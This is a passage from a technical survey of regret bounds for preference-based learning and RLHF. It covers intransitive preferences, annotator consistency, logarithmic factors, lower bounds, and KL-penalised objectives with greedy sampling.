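By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time, and no set of scores can produce this cycle.

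The fitted scores now depend on which pairs the learner compares. A learner that compared only A with B and B with C would infer that A's score is 0.38 above B's and B's is 0.38 above C's. It would then predict that A beats C 68% of the time, when the true rate is 41%. A learner that compared only B with C and C with A would rank B first.

Regret against a best policy is also no longer meaningful, because every option loses to another. If A is the benchmark, a learner that always plays C has negative preference regret.

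Di and colleagues list the usual replacements for the best option. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, but none exists here. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of others. A Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the others. A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time. In the symmetric cycle, all three options tie under Copeland and Borda, and the von Neumann winner is an equal mixture of the three.

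In a less symmetric cycle, these candidates give different results. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, Copeland still gives a three-way tie. The Borda winner is A, with an average win rate of 60%. The von Neumann winner puts 60% probability on C and 20% each on A and B.

Of the four kinds of winner, only a Condorcet winner can fail to exist. But a Copeland or Borda winner may lose to another option most of the time, as A does to C here. The von Neumann winner is a mixture of options that no option beats more than half the time, and the minimax theorem for two-player games guarantees that one exists. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other, which is always true if mixtures count as policies. Their pair features can also represent cyclic preferences, so their bound still applies.

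A bound on this regret may guarantee very little, however. In both cycles above, the von Neumann winner beats each single option exactly half the time, so any policy has zero regret, including always playing A, which C beats. A more useful measure is how often the strongest opponent beats the learner's policy. Their algorithm is designed to keep this low, since it only runs policies that no other policy beats by more than the margin of error. In work on language models, the search for a von Neumann winner is called Nash learning from human feedback. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as the replacement for reward maximisation when preferences are not transitive.

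### How people answer

Most studies report how often two annotators agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement on a sample of 300 pairs of language-model responses and cites a range of 60% to 75% in earlier work. In *SocialArena* (2026), which offered four labels instead of two, all three annotators agreed on 39% of items and all differed on 8%, so any given pair of annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average.

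Annotator agreement gives an estimate of the average slope of $\sigma$ but doesn't test whether the model fits. If a random annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $1 - 2p(1-p)$. Under a shared Bradley–Terry model, $p(1-p)$ is the slope. An agreement rate of 71.4% therefore implies an average slope of 0.143, more than half the maximum of 0.25, so a typical comparison is quite informative. But $\kappa$ depends on the slope at the flattest point, which can be much smaller than the average. Unanimity among three annotators doesn't test the model either, since its probability, $1-3p(1-p)$, follows from the agreement rate.

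The rubric study calls 71.4% a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but it is the lowest value that bound could have. A model that always picks the side most experts prefer would match a single expert's label 71.4% of the time only if every pair either had unanimous agreement or split the experts evenly. If all pairs were equally hard, it would match 82.7% of the time.

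Disagreement between people can come from noise or from lasting differences in their preferences. If 73% of answers favour a response, each person might choose it 73% of the time, or 73% of people might always choose it. Raheja and Pochhi report a result from Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. Asking the same person the same question twice also helps, because people with fixed preferences would repeat their answers.

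*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested 10 people on a total of 75 comparisons, three days apart. They chose the same side 68% of the time. When their first preference had been slight, the rate was 59% (17 of 29), which could easily be chance. In the other 46 comparisons, it was 74%. People were no more consistent with themselves than the experts in the rubric study were with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise. But the sample is tiny, and the two studies used different tasks.

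As Bradley–Terry predicts, stronger preferences were repeated more often. The study kept only strong preferences for testing models, but a learner that did the same when estimating $w^*$ would lose the near-ties and overestimate the score gaps.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found less orderly behaviour in ratings on a 100-point scale. The same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Comparisons may be more consistent than ratings, because a person who is harsher on a given day lowers both items' scores, and the change cancels.

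They also argue that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the bias is real, it would persist and make $\omega$ grow with $T$.

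Testing the Bradley–Terry model requires win rates for every pair among at least three options. Under the model, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that A beat C at least 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only at least 50%, which just rules out cycles.

Even the weakest condition is hard to confirm. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests start by assuming transitivity, so failing to reject it is not evidence for it. Toyoda's test starts by assuming that transitivity fails. With three options and observed win rates of 60% in a consistent order, it needs about 106 answers for each pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. Three answers per pair are too few, because even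 if all nine fit the order, coin flips would produce the three answers for any one pair one time in eight. Toyoda cites reports of intransitive patterns in psychology experiments and competitive video games, but these do not show how common such patterns are when people compare language-model responses.

The evidence is clearer for language models as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for the order and labels of the options. No single score with independent, identically distributed noise can explain these choices, whatever the link function. Language-model annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this does not rule out such violations, because judges who all share the same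 preference cycle would agree perfectly.

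## Reading the logarithmic factors and testing tightness

The theorem for known dynamics bounds regret by $\kappa d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic and constant factors. For ten features and a million comparisons, those factors make the bound about 300 times larger than $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

### Where each logarithm comes from

Most of the logarithms in the theorem are in $\beta_T$, which sets the radius of the confidence set, and $\alpha$, which accounts for the loss in passing from trajectories to policies. The sizes below are for $d=10$, $B=W=1$, $T=10^6$ and $\delta=0.0024$.

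| Term | Source | Size | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d\log(1+T/d)$, under the root in $\beta_T$ | Confidence set valid in all rounds and directions | 230 | Mostly, in ordinary linear bandits |
| $\log(1/\delta)$, under the root in $\beta_T$ | Failure probability | 6 | No, but small |
| $d\log(1+2T)$, under the root in $\alpha$ | Grid of directions | 145 | Yes |
| $d\log T$, under the root in $\alpha$ | Repeating the grid argument in every round | 138 | Yes |
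| $d\log(1/\delta)$, under the root in $\alpha$ | Failure probability | 60 | Yes |
| $2d\log(1+T/d)$, under the final root | Determinant lemma | 230 | Not if the choices change every round |
| $1+\log_2T$, multiplying $\delta$ | Variance not known in advance | 21 | Yes |

The entries in the first and sixth rows are equal because both measure how much the determinant of the data matrix can grow. The regret bound contains the square root of each, so together they contribute a factor of $\log T$.

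The three rows for $\alpha$ disappear in the proof that uses $V_t$ throughout, and their values are larger than necessary even in the original proof. The grid has $(1+2T)^d$ points, so the logarithm of that number needs the factor $d$, but $\log T$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ do not. Removing $d$ from those two terms lowers $\alpha$ from 371 to 257.

The last row comes from the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues. It must hold for any variance, so its proof treats about $\log_2T$ ranges of variance separately, and each can fail with probability $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a million rounds, the bound on the total failure probability is $0.05\times20.9=1.05$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee requires $\delta=0.0024$.

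### Which logarithms can go

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2019) similarly traces the logarithmic factors to their sources for an ordinary linear bandit with $n$ options per round. The standard analysis of the SupLinUCB algorithm had three factors of $\sqrt{\log T}$: one from requiring accurate estimates in all rounds, one from the determinant lemma, and one from dividing the data into about $\log T$ layers. The paper removed the first and the third.

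They remove the first by letting the confidence level vary. The usual analysis gives every estimate the same failure probability, about $1/T$. But a failure adds little regret when the option's uncertainty norm $\omega$ is small, so such estimates can be allowed to fail more often. This changes the $\log T$ in the confidence width to $\log(T\omega^2/d)$, which shrinks as the learner gathers data and reaches a constant when $\omega^2$ is about $d/T$.

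*Tight Regret Bounds for Infinite-armed Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended this to infinitely many options, with regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log T}$ up to powers of $\log\log T$. Its proof also shows how much of $\beta_T$ arises because the learner uses earlier answers to choose later data. If the noise is independent of the choices, the estimation error at a given time is of order $\sqrt d+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, with no $\log T$. In the example, $\sqrt d$ is 3.2, while the corresponding part of $\beta_T$ is 15.2.

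The factor from the determinant lemma cannot be removed if the available options can change from round to round. Li, Wang and Zhou constructed sequences of options on which every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{dT\log n\,\log(T/d)}$, for $n$ up to $2^{d/2}$. Options change in this way when, for example, a learner sees a new prompt before choosing two responses. The lower bound does not apply to the theorem's setting, where the learner chooses policies under known dynamics, because the set of vectors $\phi(\pi)$ is the same in every round.

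The lemma cannot be improved for arbitrary sequences. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, point out that even with one feature, the sum of the uncertainty norms can be of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. This happens when the feature differences keep growing, so that each adds about the same small fraction to the data matrix. With one feature and $\kappa\lambda\ge4B^2$, the logarithm disappears if the differences never grow, because the matrix in round $t$ is at least $t\,\bar x_t^2$, so the norm is at most $1/\sqrt t$ and the sum is at most $2\sqrt T$. This argument does not carry over directly to several features, because the differences can grow in one direction while shrinking in others.

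When the set of options is fixed, the best rate may have no logarithmic factor. For example, *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) proves upper and lower bounds of order $d\sqrt T$ when the options form the unit sphere.

### The bound in numbers

Take $d=10$, $B=W=1$, $T=10^6$ and a 95% guarantee. The ingredients are

$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa &= 2+e^2+e^{-2} = 9.52, \qquad \lambda = 4/\kappa = 0.42, \qquad \log(1+T/d) = 11.5,\\
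\beta_T &= \sqrt{0.42}+\sqrt{6.0+20\times11.5} = 16.0,\\
\alpha &= 20\sqrt{10\times34.4} = 371,\\
\sqrt{2Td\log(1+T/d)} &= 15{,}170.
\end{aligned}$$

The bound is therefore

$$R_T^{\text{scr}} \le (8\times9.52\times16.0+2\times371)\times15{,}170 \approx 30\text{ million}.$$

Regret cannot exceed $2BWT$, which is 2 million. The noise term contributes 18.5 million to the bound and $\alpha$ contributes 11.3 million. Most of the noise term is the product of $d\sqrt T=10{,}000$, $\kappa=9.5$, a logarithm of 11.5 and a numerical constant of 16. Removing every logarithm would lower the bound less than removing the constant.

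The bound falls below $2T$ only after about 500 million comparisons. Even then it is almost uninformative, since it allows an average loss of nearly 2 per round. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 only after about 360 billion comparisons.

The next table compares four versions of the bound, all with the corrected $\kappa$ and $\lambda$. The first keeps the published width and multiplier with $\delta=0.05$, so its nominal 95% confidence is not justified. The other three have a valid 95% guarantee. The last column is for an example in the next subsection.

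| Version | Bound at one million rounds | Rounds before it beats $2T$ | Rounds before the learner discards a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published width and multiplier | 20 million | 200 million | 1.1 million |
| Corrected theorem | 30 million | 500 million | 2.6 million |
| Using only $V_t$, without $\alpha$ | 12 million | 62 million | 200,000 |
| The same, with the sharper noise constant for single bits | 4.6 million | 7 million | 25,000 |

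### What a useless bound says about the algorithm

An algorithm can perform well even when its worst-case regret bound exceeds the trivial bound, because the worst-case bound has to cover the least favourable rewards, features and noise, and each step of the proof adds some slack.

Part of the slack here, however, is in the algorithm itself, because the learner uses the width $\gamma_t$ to decide which policies to discard. Suppose the policies' feature vectors fill the unit ball in ten dimensions, each policy always produces the same trajectory, and $w^*$ has length 1. The most uncertain pair then consists of two opposite vectors of length 1. The learner cycles through ten perpendicular directions, and after $t$ rounds the data matrix is about $0.4t$ in each direction.

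For two policies whose features differ by a vector of length $\ell$, the estimated lead is at most $\ell$, since $w_t^L$ has length at most 1. The margin of error is $\gamma_t\ell/\sqrt{0.4t}$. After a million rounds, $\gamma_t$ is 981 and $\sqrt{0.4t}$ is 632, so the margin still exceeds every possible lead and the learner has discarded nothing. Two opposite policies have an average score of 0, while the best policy scores 1, so the learner loses exactly one point per round, for a total regret of one million.

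A much simpler learner does far better in this example. It plays 7,000 opposite pairs, 700 in each direction, and then fills both slots with the policy it estimates to be best for the rest of the run. Exploration adds 7,000 points of regret. Each weight then has a standard error of about 0.04. On a ball, an error in direction lowers the reward by only about half its square, so the chosen policy falls short by about 0.007. This adds another 7,000 points, for a total regret of about 14,000.

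This comparison favours the simple learner, which would do worse on a set of policies with corners. But it shows that a loose width can hurt performance. The simulations of GINOP described earlier also suggest this. Someone implementing the algorithm would tune $\gamma_t$ and so lose the guarantee.

### A lower bound of order d√T

An upper bound is tight if no algorithm can do much better. The standard way to show this is to construct a family of problems that are hard to tell apart but have different best options. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) uses a family based on the corners of a hypercube for logistic bandits. The construction for ordinary linear bandits is similar.

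An option is a list of $d$ signs, $u\in\{-1,1\}^d$. The problem has a hidden list $v$, and option $u$ gives a reward of 1 with probability

$$\mu(u)=\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\sum_{i=1}^d u_iv_i,$$

and 0 otherwise. The best option is $u=v$, and each wrong sign costs $2\varepsilon/d$.

1. Reversing one hidden sign changes the mean reward of any option by $2\varepsilon/d$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how well data distinguish two hypotheses, is therefore at most about $16\varepsilon^2/d^2$ per pull.
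2. Divergences add up over rounds. With $\varepsilon=d/(10\sqrt T)$, the total after $T$ pulls is at most about 0.16.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently a learner can behave under two such hypotheses, the learner gets any given sign wrong at least 36% of the time, averaged over the two possibilities.
4. The average loss per round is then at least $0.36\times2\varepsilon$, or $0.07\,d/\sqrt T$. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is at least $0.07\,d\sqrt T$ for some $v$.

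The proof requires $T$ to be large compared with $d^2$, so that $\varepsilon$ is small. The dimension enters because the learner has to find $d$ separate signs, and every pull gives only a little information about each.

On a ball, the learner could learn one coordinate faster by making it longer at the expense of the others. *A Perturbation Approach to Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) handles this by counting each coordinate's loss only up to a stopping time. In its slightly different feedback model, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to a logarithmic factor, so the power of $d$ depends on the feedback as well as on the options. (Lower bounds need checking too. According to *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, the lower bound in an earlier paper by Dani and colleagues was not entirely correct as first published, and a corrected version followed.)

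### From ordinary pulls to duels

A reduction carries this result to preferences. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, use it for rewards that vary smoothly over a continuous set, but the argument works for any rewards of 0 or 1, including linear ones. It assumes a linear link:

$$\Pr(x\succ y)=\tfrac12\big(1+\mu(x)-\mu(y)\big).$$

Take any dueling algorithm. Whenever it asks to compare $x$ with $y$, pull each option once, declare the one with the larger reward the winner, and flip a coin if the rewards are equal. Then $x$ wins with probability

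$$\mu(x)\big(1-\mu(y)\big)+\tfrac12\Big[\mu(x)\mu(y)+\big(1-\mu(x)\big)\big(1-\mu(y)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12\big(1+\mu(x)-\mu(y)\big).$$

This is exactly the probability in a real duel, so the dueling algorithm behaves as it would with a judge. The regret from the two pulls is the sum of their gaps, while score regret counts the average, so regret over $2T$ pulls is exactly twice the score regret over $T$ duels. The lower bound for $2T$ pulls is $0.07\,d\sqrt{2T}$. Halving it shows that every dueling algorithm has score regret of at least about $0.05\,d\sqrt T$ on some problem.

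Pacchiano and colleagues support their claim of near-optimality by citing bounds for linear bandits and a reduction of this kind. The simulation above gives a linear link, but the hypercube argument also works directly for Bradley–Terry. Let option $u$ have score $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{d}\sum_iu_iv_i$. Reversing a hidden sign changes a score difference by at most $4\varepsilon/d$. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most $1/4$, so the probability of winning changes by at most $\varepsilon/d$. Repeating the four steps with $\varepsilon=0.35\,d/\sqrt T$ gives a regret of at least about $0.17\,d\sqrt T$. Li and colleagues (2024) had already proved a lower bound of this order for duels.

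With ten features and a million duels, the lower bound is about 1,700, and the corrected theorem's upper bound is 30 million.

The same calculation limits how quickly a learner can find a single good policy, even when losses along the way don't count. No algorithm can guarantee an expected gap below about $0.17\,d/\sqrt T$ after $T$ comparisons. With ten features, guaranteeing an expected gap of 0.1 takes at least about 300 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of comparisons must therefore grow as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the tolerated gap.

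### Fewer choices, smaller powers of d

The hypercube has $2^d$ options. With a much smaller number $K$ of options, the learner only has to estimate $w^*$ accurately along the feature vectors it can choose, rather than in every direction. For one fixed vector, the estimation error is a single random number, and its confidence width has no factor of $\sqrt d$. Making the confidence widths hold for all $K$ vectors at once increases them only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log K}$. The regret therefore falls from order $d\sqrt T$ to order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, apart from factors of $\log T$.

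A finite-choice bound can help even with a very large number of policies. The small environment with $2^{42}$ deterministic policies has $\log K\approx29$, so the bound could be smaller once $d$ exceeds 29. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, policies that depend only on the state and the step number already give $\log K\approx139$. The methods that achieve these bounds also have to go through the policies one by one, which is impossible with so many.

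The argument for a single vector requires noise that is independent of the learner's choices. SupLinUCB's layers provide this independence because, within each layer, the learner chooses options without using the answers already stored there. Logistic regression adds a difficulty because the weight each answer receives in the estimation error depends on the estimate, which depends on all the answers.

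Earlier methods for logistic bandits dealt with this by starting with random exploration and assuming that the options' features vary in every direction. One of them, by Jun and colleagues, has a regret bound with a leading term of $\sqrt{dT}$ without $\kappa$, but its additional terms grow at least as fast as $d^5$. *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* avoids the diversity assumption by splitting each layer's answers into two groups. The first group gives a rough estimate, which sets the weights. The second is used to improve that estimate with one Newton step, a correction based on the slope and curvature of the likelihood.

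The leading term of the method's regret bound, $\kappa\sqrt{dT}$, is smaller than $d\sqrt T$ only if $d$ exceeds $\kappa^2$, which is about 91 when $\kappa\approx 9.5$. This bound, like the others for logistic bandits, does not carry over directly to duels.

The theorem assumes that the options offered in each round do not depend on the learner's earlier actions. This assumption would fail if, for example, a user wrote each new prompt in reaction to the previous response. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, determines how much such reactions can increase regret when the feedback is a numerical reward. The table omits factors of $\log T$ and, in its first two rows, logarithmic factors in $d$ and $K$. The lower bounds for options that depend on the learner's earlier actions require $T\ge d^2$.

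| Number of options $K$ | Options fixed in advance | Options that react to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| At most $d$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $K^{1/4}\sqrt{dT}$ |
| A fixed power of $d$ (at least $d$) | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $d^{3/4}\sqrt T$ |
| $\log K$ of order $d$ | $d\sqrt T$ | $d\sqrt T$ |

With 16 features and 16 options, the rates are $4\sqrt T$ for options fixed in advance and $8\sqrt T$ for options chosen adaptively, compared with $16\sqrt T$ for an unlimited set. An adversary can exploit directions in which the learner's estimate is wrong, but not indefinitely, because the answers reveal the error.

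The proof of the upper bound uses a hypothetical helper that knows $w^*$ and corrects the learner's estimate whenever its error for some option exceeds $a$ times that option's uncertainty norm. By the determinant lemma, about $d/a^2$ corrections are enough. The learner does not have $w^*$, so it treats every possible sequence of corrections as an expert and follows the experts that do well. This adds about $\sqrt{dKT}/a$ to the regret, and the remaining errors add about $a\sqrt{dT}$. The two terms are equal at $a=K^{1/4}$, which gives the rate in the first row. There are too many sequences for the algorithm to run in polynomial time.

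### What remains unmatched in κ, B and W

For an unlimited set of policies, the upper and lower bounds agree in $d$ and $T$ up to logarithmic factors, but not in $\kappa$, $B$ or $W$.

For logistic bandits, Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound involving $\kappa$ by adding the same constant to every score, which moves all options to a flat part of $\sigma$. After $T$ rounds, the best possible guarantee on the loss in success probability is of order $d/\sqrt{\kappa_*T}$, where $1/\kappa_*$ is the slope at the best option. In a duel, the added constant cancels, so this construction gives no dependence on $\kappa$.

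When every option has a fixed score, the 2026 algorithms for duels match the leading term $d\sqrt T$, but their additive terms are still far above any known lower bound. The learner receives one bit per round, so it needs on the order of $d$ rounds to find $d$ hidden signs. If scores range from $-BW$ to $BW$, an information-theoretic calculation shows that the learner loses at least about $0.1\,BWd$ in the first $d/2$ rounds. With 20 features and $BW=5$, that is about 10 points, while GINOP's additive term $\kappa d^3$ is about 180 million.

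Random trajectories can also bring $B$ and $W$ into the leading term. Suppose the environment adds a random amount, uniform between $-M$ and $M$, to every trajectory's score through a feature whose weight the learner already knows. This does not change which policy is best, but two trajectories now often have very different scores, so the average slope of $\sigma$ falls from $1/4$ to at most $1/(2M)$. Repeating the hypercube argument raises the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{M/2}$, where $M$ can be almost as large as $BW$. At $BW=5$ this factor is about 1.6, while the $\kappa$ in the theorem's bound is 22,000.

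## Guarantees when the objective includes a KL penalty

Papers on RLHF often prove regret bounds that grow as $\log T$, although no algorithm can beat $d\sqrt T$ in the problem studied so far. Both results hold because they concern different objectives. In RLHF, developers usually maximise the reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before RLHF. Regret then compares the learner with the policy that maximises this penalised reward, which generally differs from the policy that maximises the reward alone.

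### The best penalised policy

Consider a single prompt, so that a policy is a probability distribution over responses $\tau$. (With many prompts, every formula below becomes an average over prompts.) The penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[s(\tau)] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}.$$

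The penalty has weight $1/\eta$, so a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. To find the maximum, define the Gibbs policy

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\eta s(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\eta s(\tau)}.$$

Solving this for $s(\tau)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac1\eta\log Z - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

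The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy loses exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)/\eta$.

Suppose there are two responses with scores 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With $\eta=1$, the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises the penalised objective picks the better response 73% of the time. It has zero penalised regret but a score regret of 0.27 per round, so a bound on penalised regret does not by itself bound score regret. Always picking the better response gives zero score regret but a penalised regret of 0.31 per round.

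### Why errors cost only their square

Suppose the learner estimates the scores as $\hat s$ and plays the Gibbs policy for $\hat s$. Let $\Delta = \hat s - s$ be the error, and let $\pi_\gamma$ be the Gibbs policy for $s+\gamma\Delta$, so that $\pi_0$ is the best policy and $\pi_1$ is the learner's. Define

$$\psi(\gamma) = \log\sum_\tau \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\eta(s(\tau)+\gamma\Delta(\tau))}.$$

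Differentiating gives $\psi'(\gamma)=\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta]$ and $\psi''(\gamma)=\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta)$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_0)$ equals $\psi'(1)-\psi(1)+\psi(0)$, which is the integral of $\gamma\psi''(\gamma)$ from 0 to 1. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_1) = \eta\int_0^1 \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\gamma}(\Delta)\,d\gamma. \tag{6}$$

For small errors, this is about $\tfrac\eta2\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\Delta)$. In the example with $\eta=1$, overestimating the score gap by 0.1 costs about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.01 costs about 0.00001. (*When Greedy Sampling Explores* derives an upper bound of the same form from the mean value theorem, with $\eta$ in place of $\eta/2$.)

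Without the penalty, the learner picks whichever response has the higher estimated score. If the estimate reverses the order, the learner loses the whole gap between the true scores, which can be as large as the error. With the penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and because the objective is smooth at its maximum, this lowers it very little. Formula (6) also suits preference feedback, because comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every score, and such a constant does not change the variance.

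With the KL penalty, the loss in each round is proportional to $u_t^2$, the square of the uncertainty norm, and the determinant lemma bounds the sum of these squares directly. The proof for the unpenalised objective used the sum of the $u_t$ instead, which can be much larger. In the earlier one-feature example, the squares add up to 9.8 over 10,000 rounds, while the $u_t$ add up to 199.

A quadratic loss is not enough by itself to improve on $d\sqrt T$ regret. When the options form a ball, the loss is also quadratic in the error, but $d\sqrt T$ is still the best possible rate because the learner has to play options away from the best one to learn about other directions. With a KL penalty, the best policy is random, so the learner can keep collecting information while playing close to it.

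### Logarithmic regret through optimism

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved the first regret bound of order $\log T$ for this objective. The learner observes a noisy numerical reward rather than a preference. It is given $N$ candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is the true one. In each round it fits a reward function by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the Gibbs policy for the sum.

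Formula (6) involves the policies $\pi_\gamma$, but the data come from the policies the learner has played. The bonus resolves this mismatch. With high probability, it makes the optimistic score at least the true score for every response, so $\Delta\ge0$. Raising $\gamma$ then moves probability towards responses with larger $\Delta$, so $\mathbb E_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]$ is largest at $\gamma=1$, where $\pi_1$ is the policy the learner plays. The loss is therefore at most $\tfrac\eta2\mathbb E_{\pi_1}[\Delta^2]$, and $\Delta$ is at most twice the bonus.

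The resulting bound is of order

$$\eta\, d_E \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension, a measure of how long a class of functions can keep surprising the learner. The uncertainty of a response is the largest disagreement about it between any two candidates, relative to their disagreement on past data. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum of squared uncertainties over $T$ rounds, with each term capped at 1.

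For linear rewards, the uncertainty reduces to the uncertainty norm, and the determinant lemma bounds $d_E$ by order $d\log T$. A fine grid of $N$ vectors can replace the infinite set of weight vectors, with $\log N$ also of order $d\log T$. The "logarithmic" bound is then of order $\eta d^2\log^2T$, which is quadratic in both $d$ and $\log T$.

(The theorem sets the bonus multiplier to $16\log(NT/\delta)$. The multiplier enters the regret squared, so the stated bound requires the square root of this value.)

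Earlier analyses of the same objective obtained only $\sqrt T$ regret bounds. According to Zhao and colleagues, those analyses discarded the amount by which the learner's policy beats $\pi^*$ under the optimistic scores. This leaves a sum of bonuses, as in the unpenalised proof, instead of a sum of squared bonuses.

The result extends to episodes of $H$ steps with unknown dynamics, with an extra factor of $H^2$ in the bound. The proof replaces the best policy with the learner's policy one step at a time, which makes each replacement a one-step problem. It assumes that the learner's function class can represent the optimal values and is closed under the step-by-step planning calculation.

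### Greedy sampling

In October 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proved the same growth in $T$ for preference feedback, with no exploration bonus. In each round the learner:

1. fits the scores to past comparisons by maximum likelihood;
2. draws one response from the Gibbs policy for the fitted scores and another from the reference policy;
3. asks the judge which is better.

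"Greedy" here means that the learner treats its estimate as correct. It still samples responses at random instead of always picking the top one.

Without a penalty, a greedy learner can reject a good response after a few unlucky comparisons and never try it again. The penalty prevents this. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every Gibbs policy satisfies

$$e^{-\eta} \le \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} \le e^{\eta},$$

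so the learner keeps sampling every response that the reference policy can produce.

The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, scores between 0 and 1, and a finite list of candidates that includes the true reward. It gives a bound of order $e^\eta d_E\log(NT/\delta)$, but is stated mainly to show the dependence on $T$. According to the reading in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, the detailed proof has a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$.

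The regret includes only the learned policy's losses, as in other methods with a fixed reference policy, because including the reference policy's losses would make the regret linear in $T$.

The paper also covers preferences that no score can represent. The target is then the equilibrium of a penalised game between two policies, the counterpart of the von Neumann winner. The original proof for this case has a term of order $\eta^3e^{9\eta}$, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* reduces the factor to $\eta e^\eta$. At $\eta=5$, the factor falls from about $4\times10^{21}$ to about 740.

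### Removing the eluder dimension

For the same greedy algorithm under Bradley–Terry, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (September 2026) replaces the eluder dimension with $\log T$. The assumptions are unchanged, and the bound is of order

$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\log T\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The proof has three steps.

1. With high probability, the squared errors in the fitted score differences, averaged over the responses each past round could have produced and then summed over rounds, come to at most $24e^2\log(2NT^3/\delta)$.
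2. Two Gibbs policies never differ by more than a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ in the probability of any response. The squared error under any $\pi_\gamma$ is therefore at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the average past error, which is of order $\log(NT/\delta)/(t-1)$.
3. The terms $1/(t-1)$ add up to at most $1+\log T$.

The bound does not depend on the eluder dimension because each new response comes from nearly the same distribution as the old ones. Functions in a large class may agree on past data and still differ on many other responses, but the learner rarely encounters responses unlike those it has already seen.

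The factor $e^{2\eta}$ can be reduced to $e^\eta$ without changing the algorithm. One response in each pair comes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, independently of the other. The expected squared error in their score difference is therefore at least $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\Delta)$, so step 1 also bounds this variance. Since $\pi_\gamma$ is at most $e^\eta\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the variance under $\pi_\gamma$ is at most $e^\eta$ times as large. With formula (6), this gives

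$$\text{penalised regret} \le \frac\eta2 + 12\,\eta\,e^{2+\eta}(1+\log T)\log\frac{2NT^3}{\delta}.$$

This argument uses only the reference responses. It would work just as well if the learner drew both responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in every round, so the bound does not reflect any benefit from collecting data with the improved policy.

### How large the exponential factor is

The table evaluates both versions for a million candidate rewards and 95% confidence. Its last two columns show when each bound, with all constants and logarithms, falls below the trivial one. (By formula (6), a Gibbs policy for scores between 0 and 1 cannot lose more than $\eta/2$ per round, and it never loses more than 2.)

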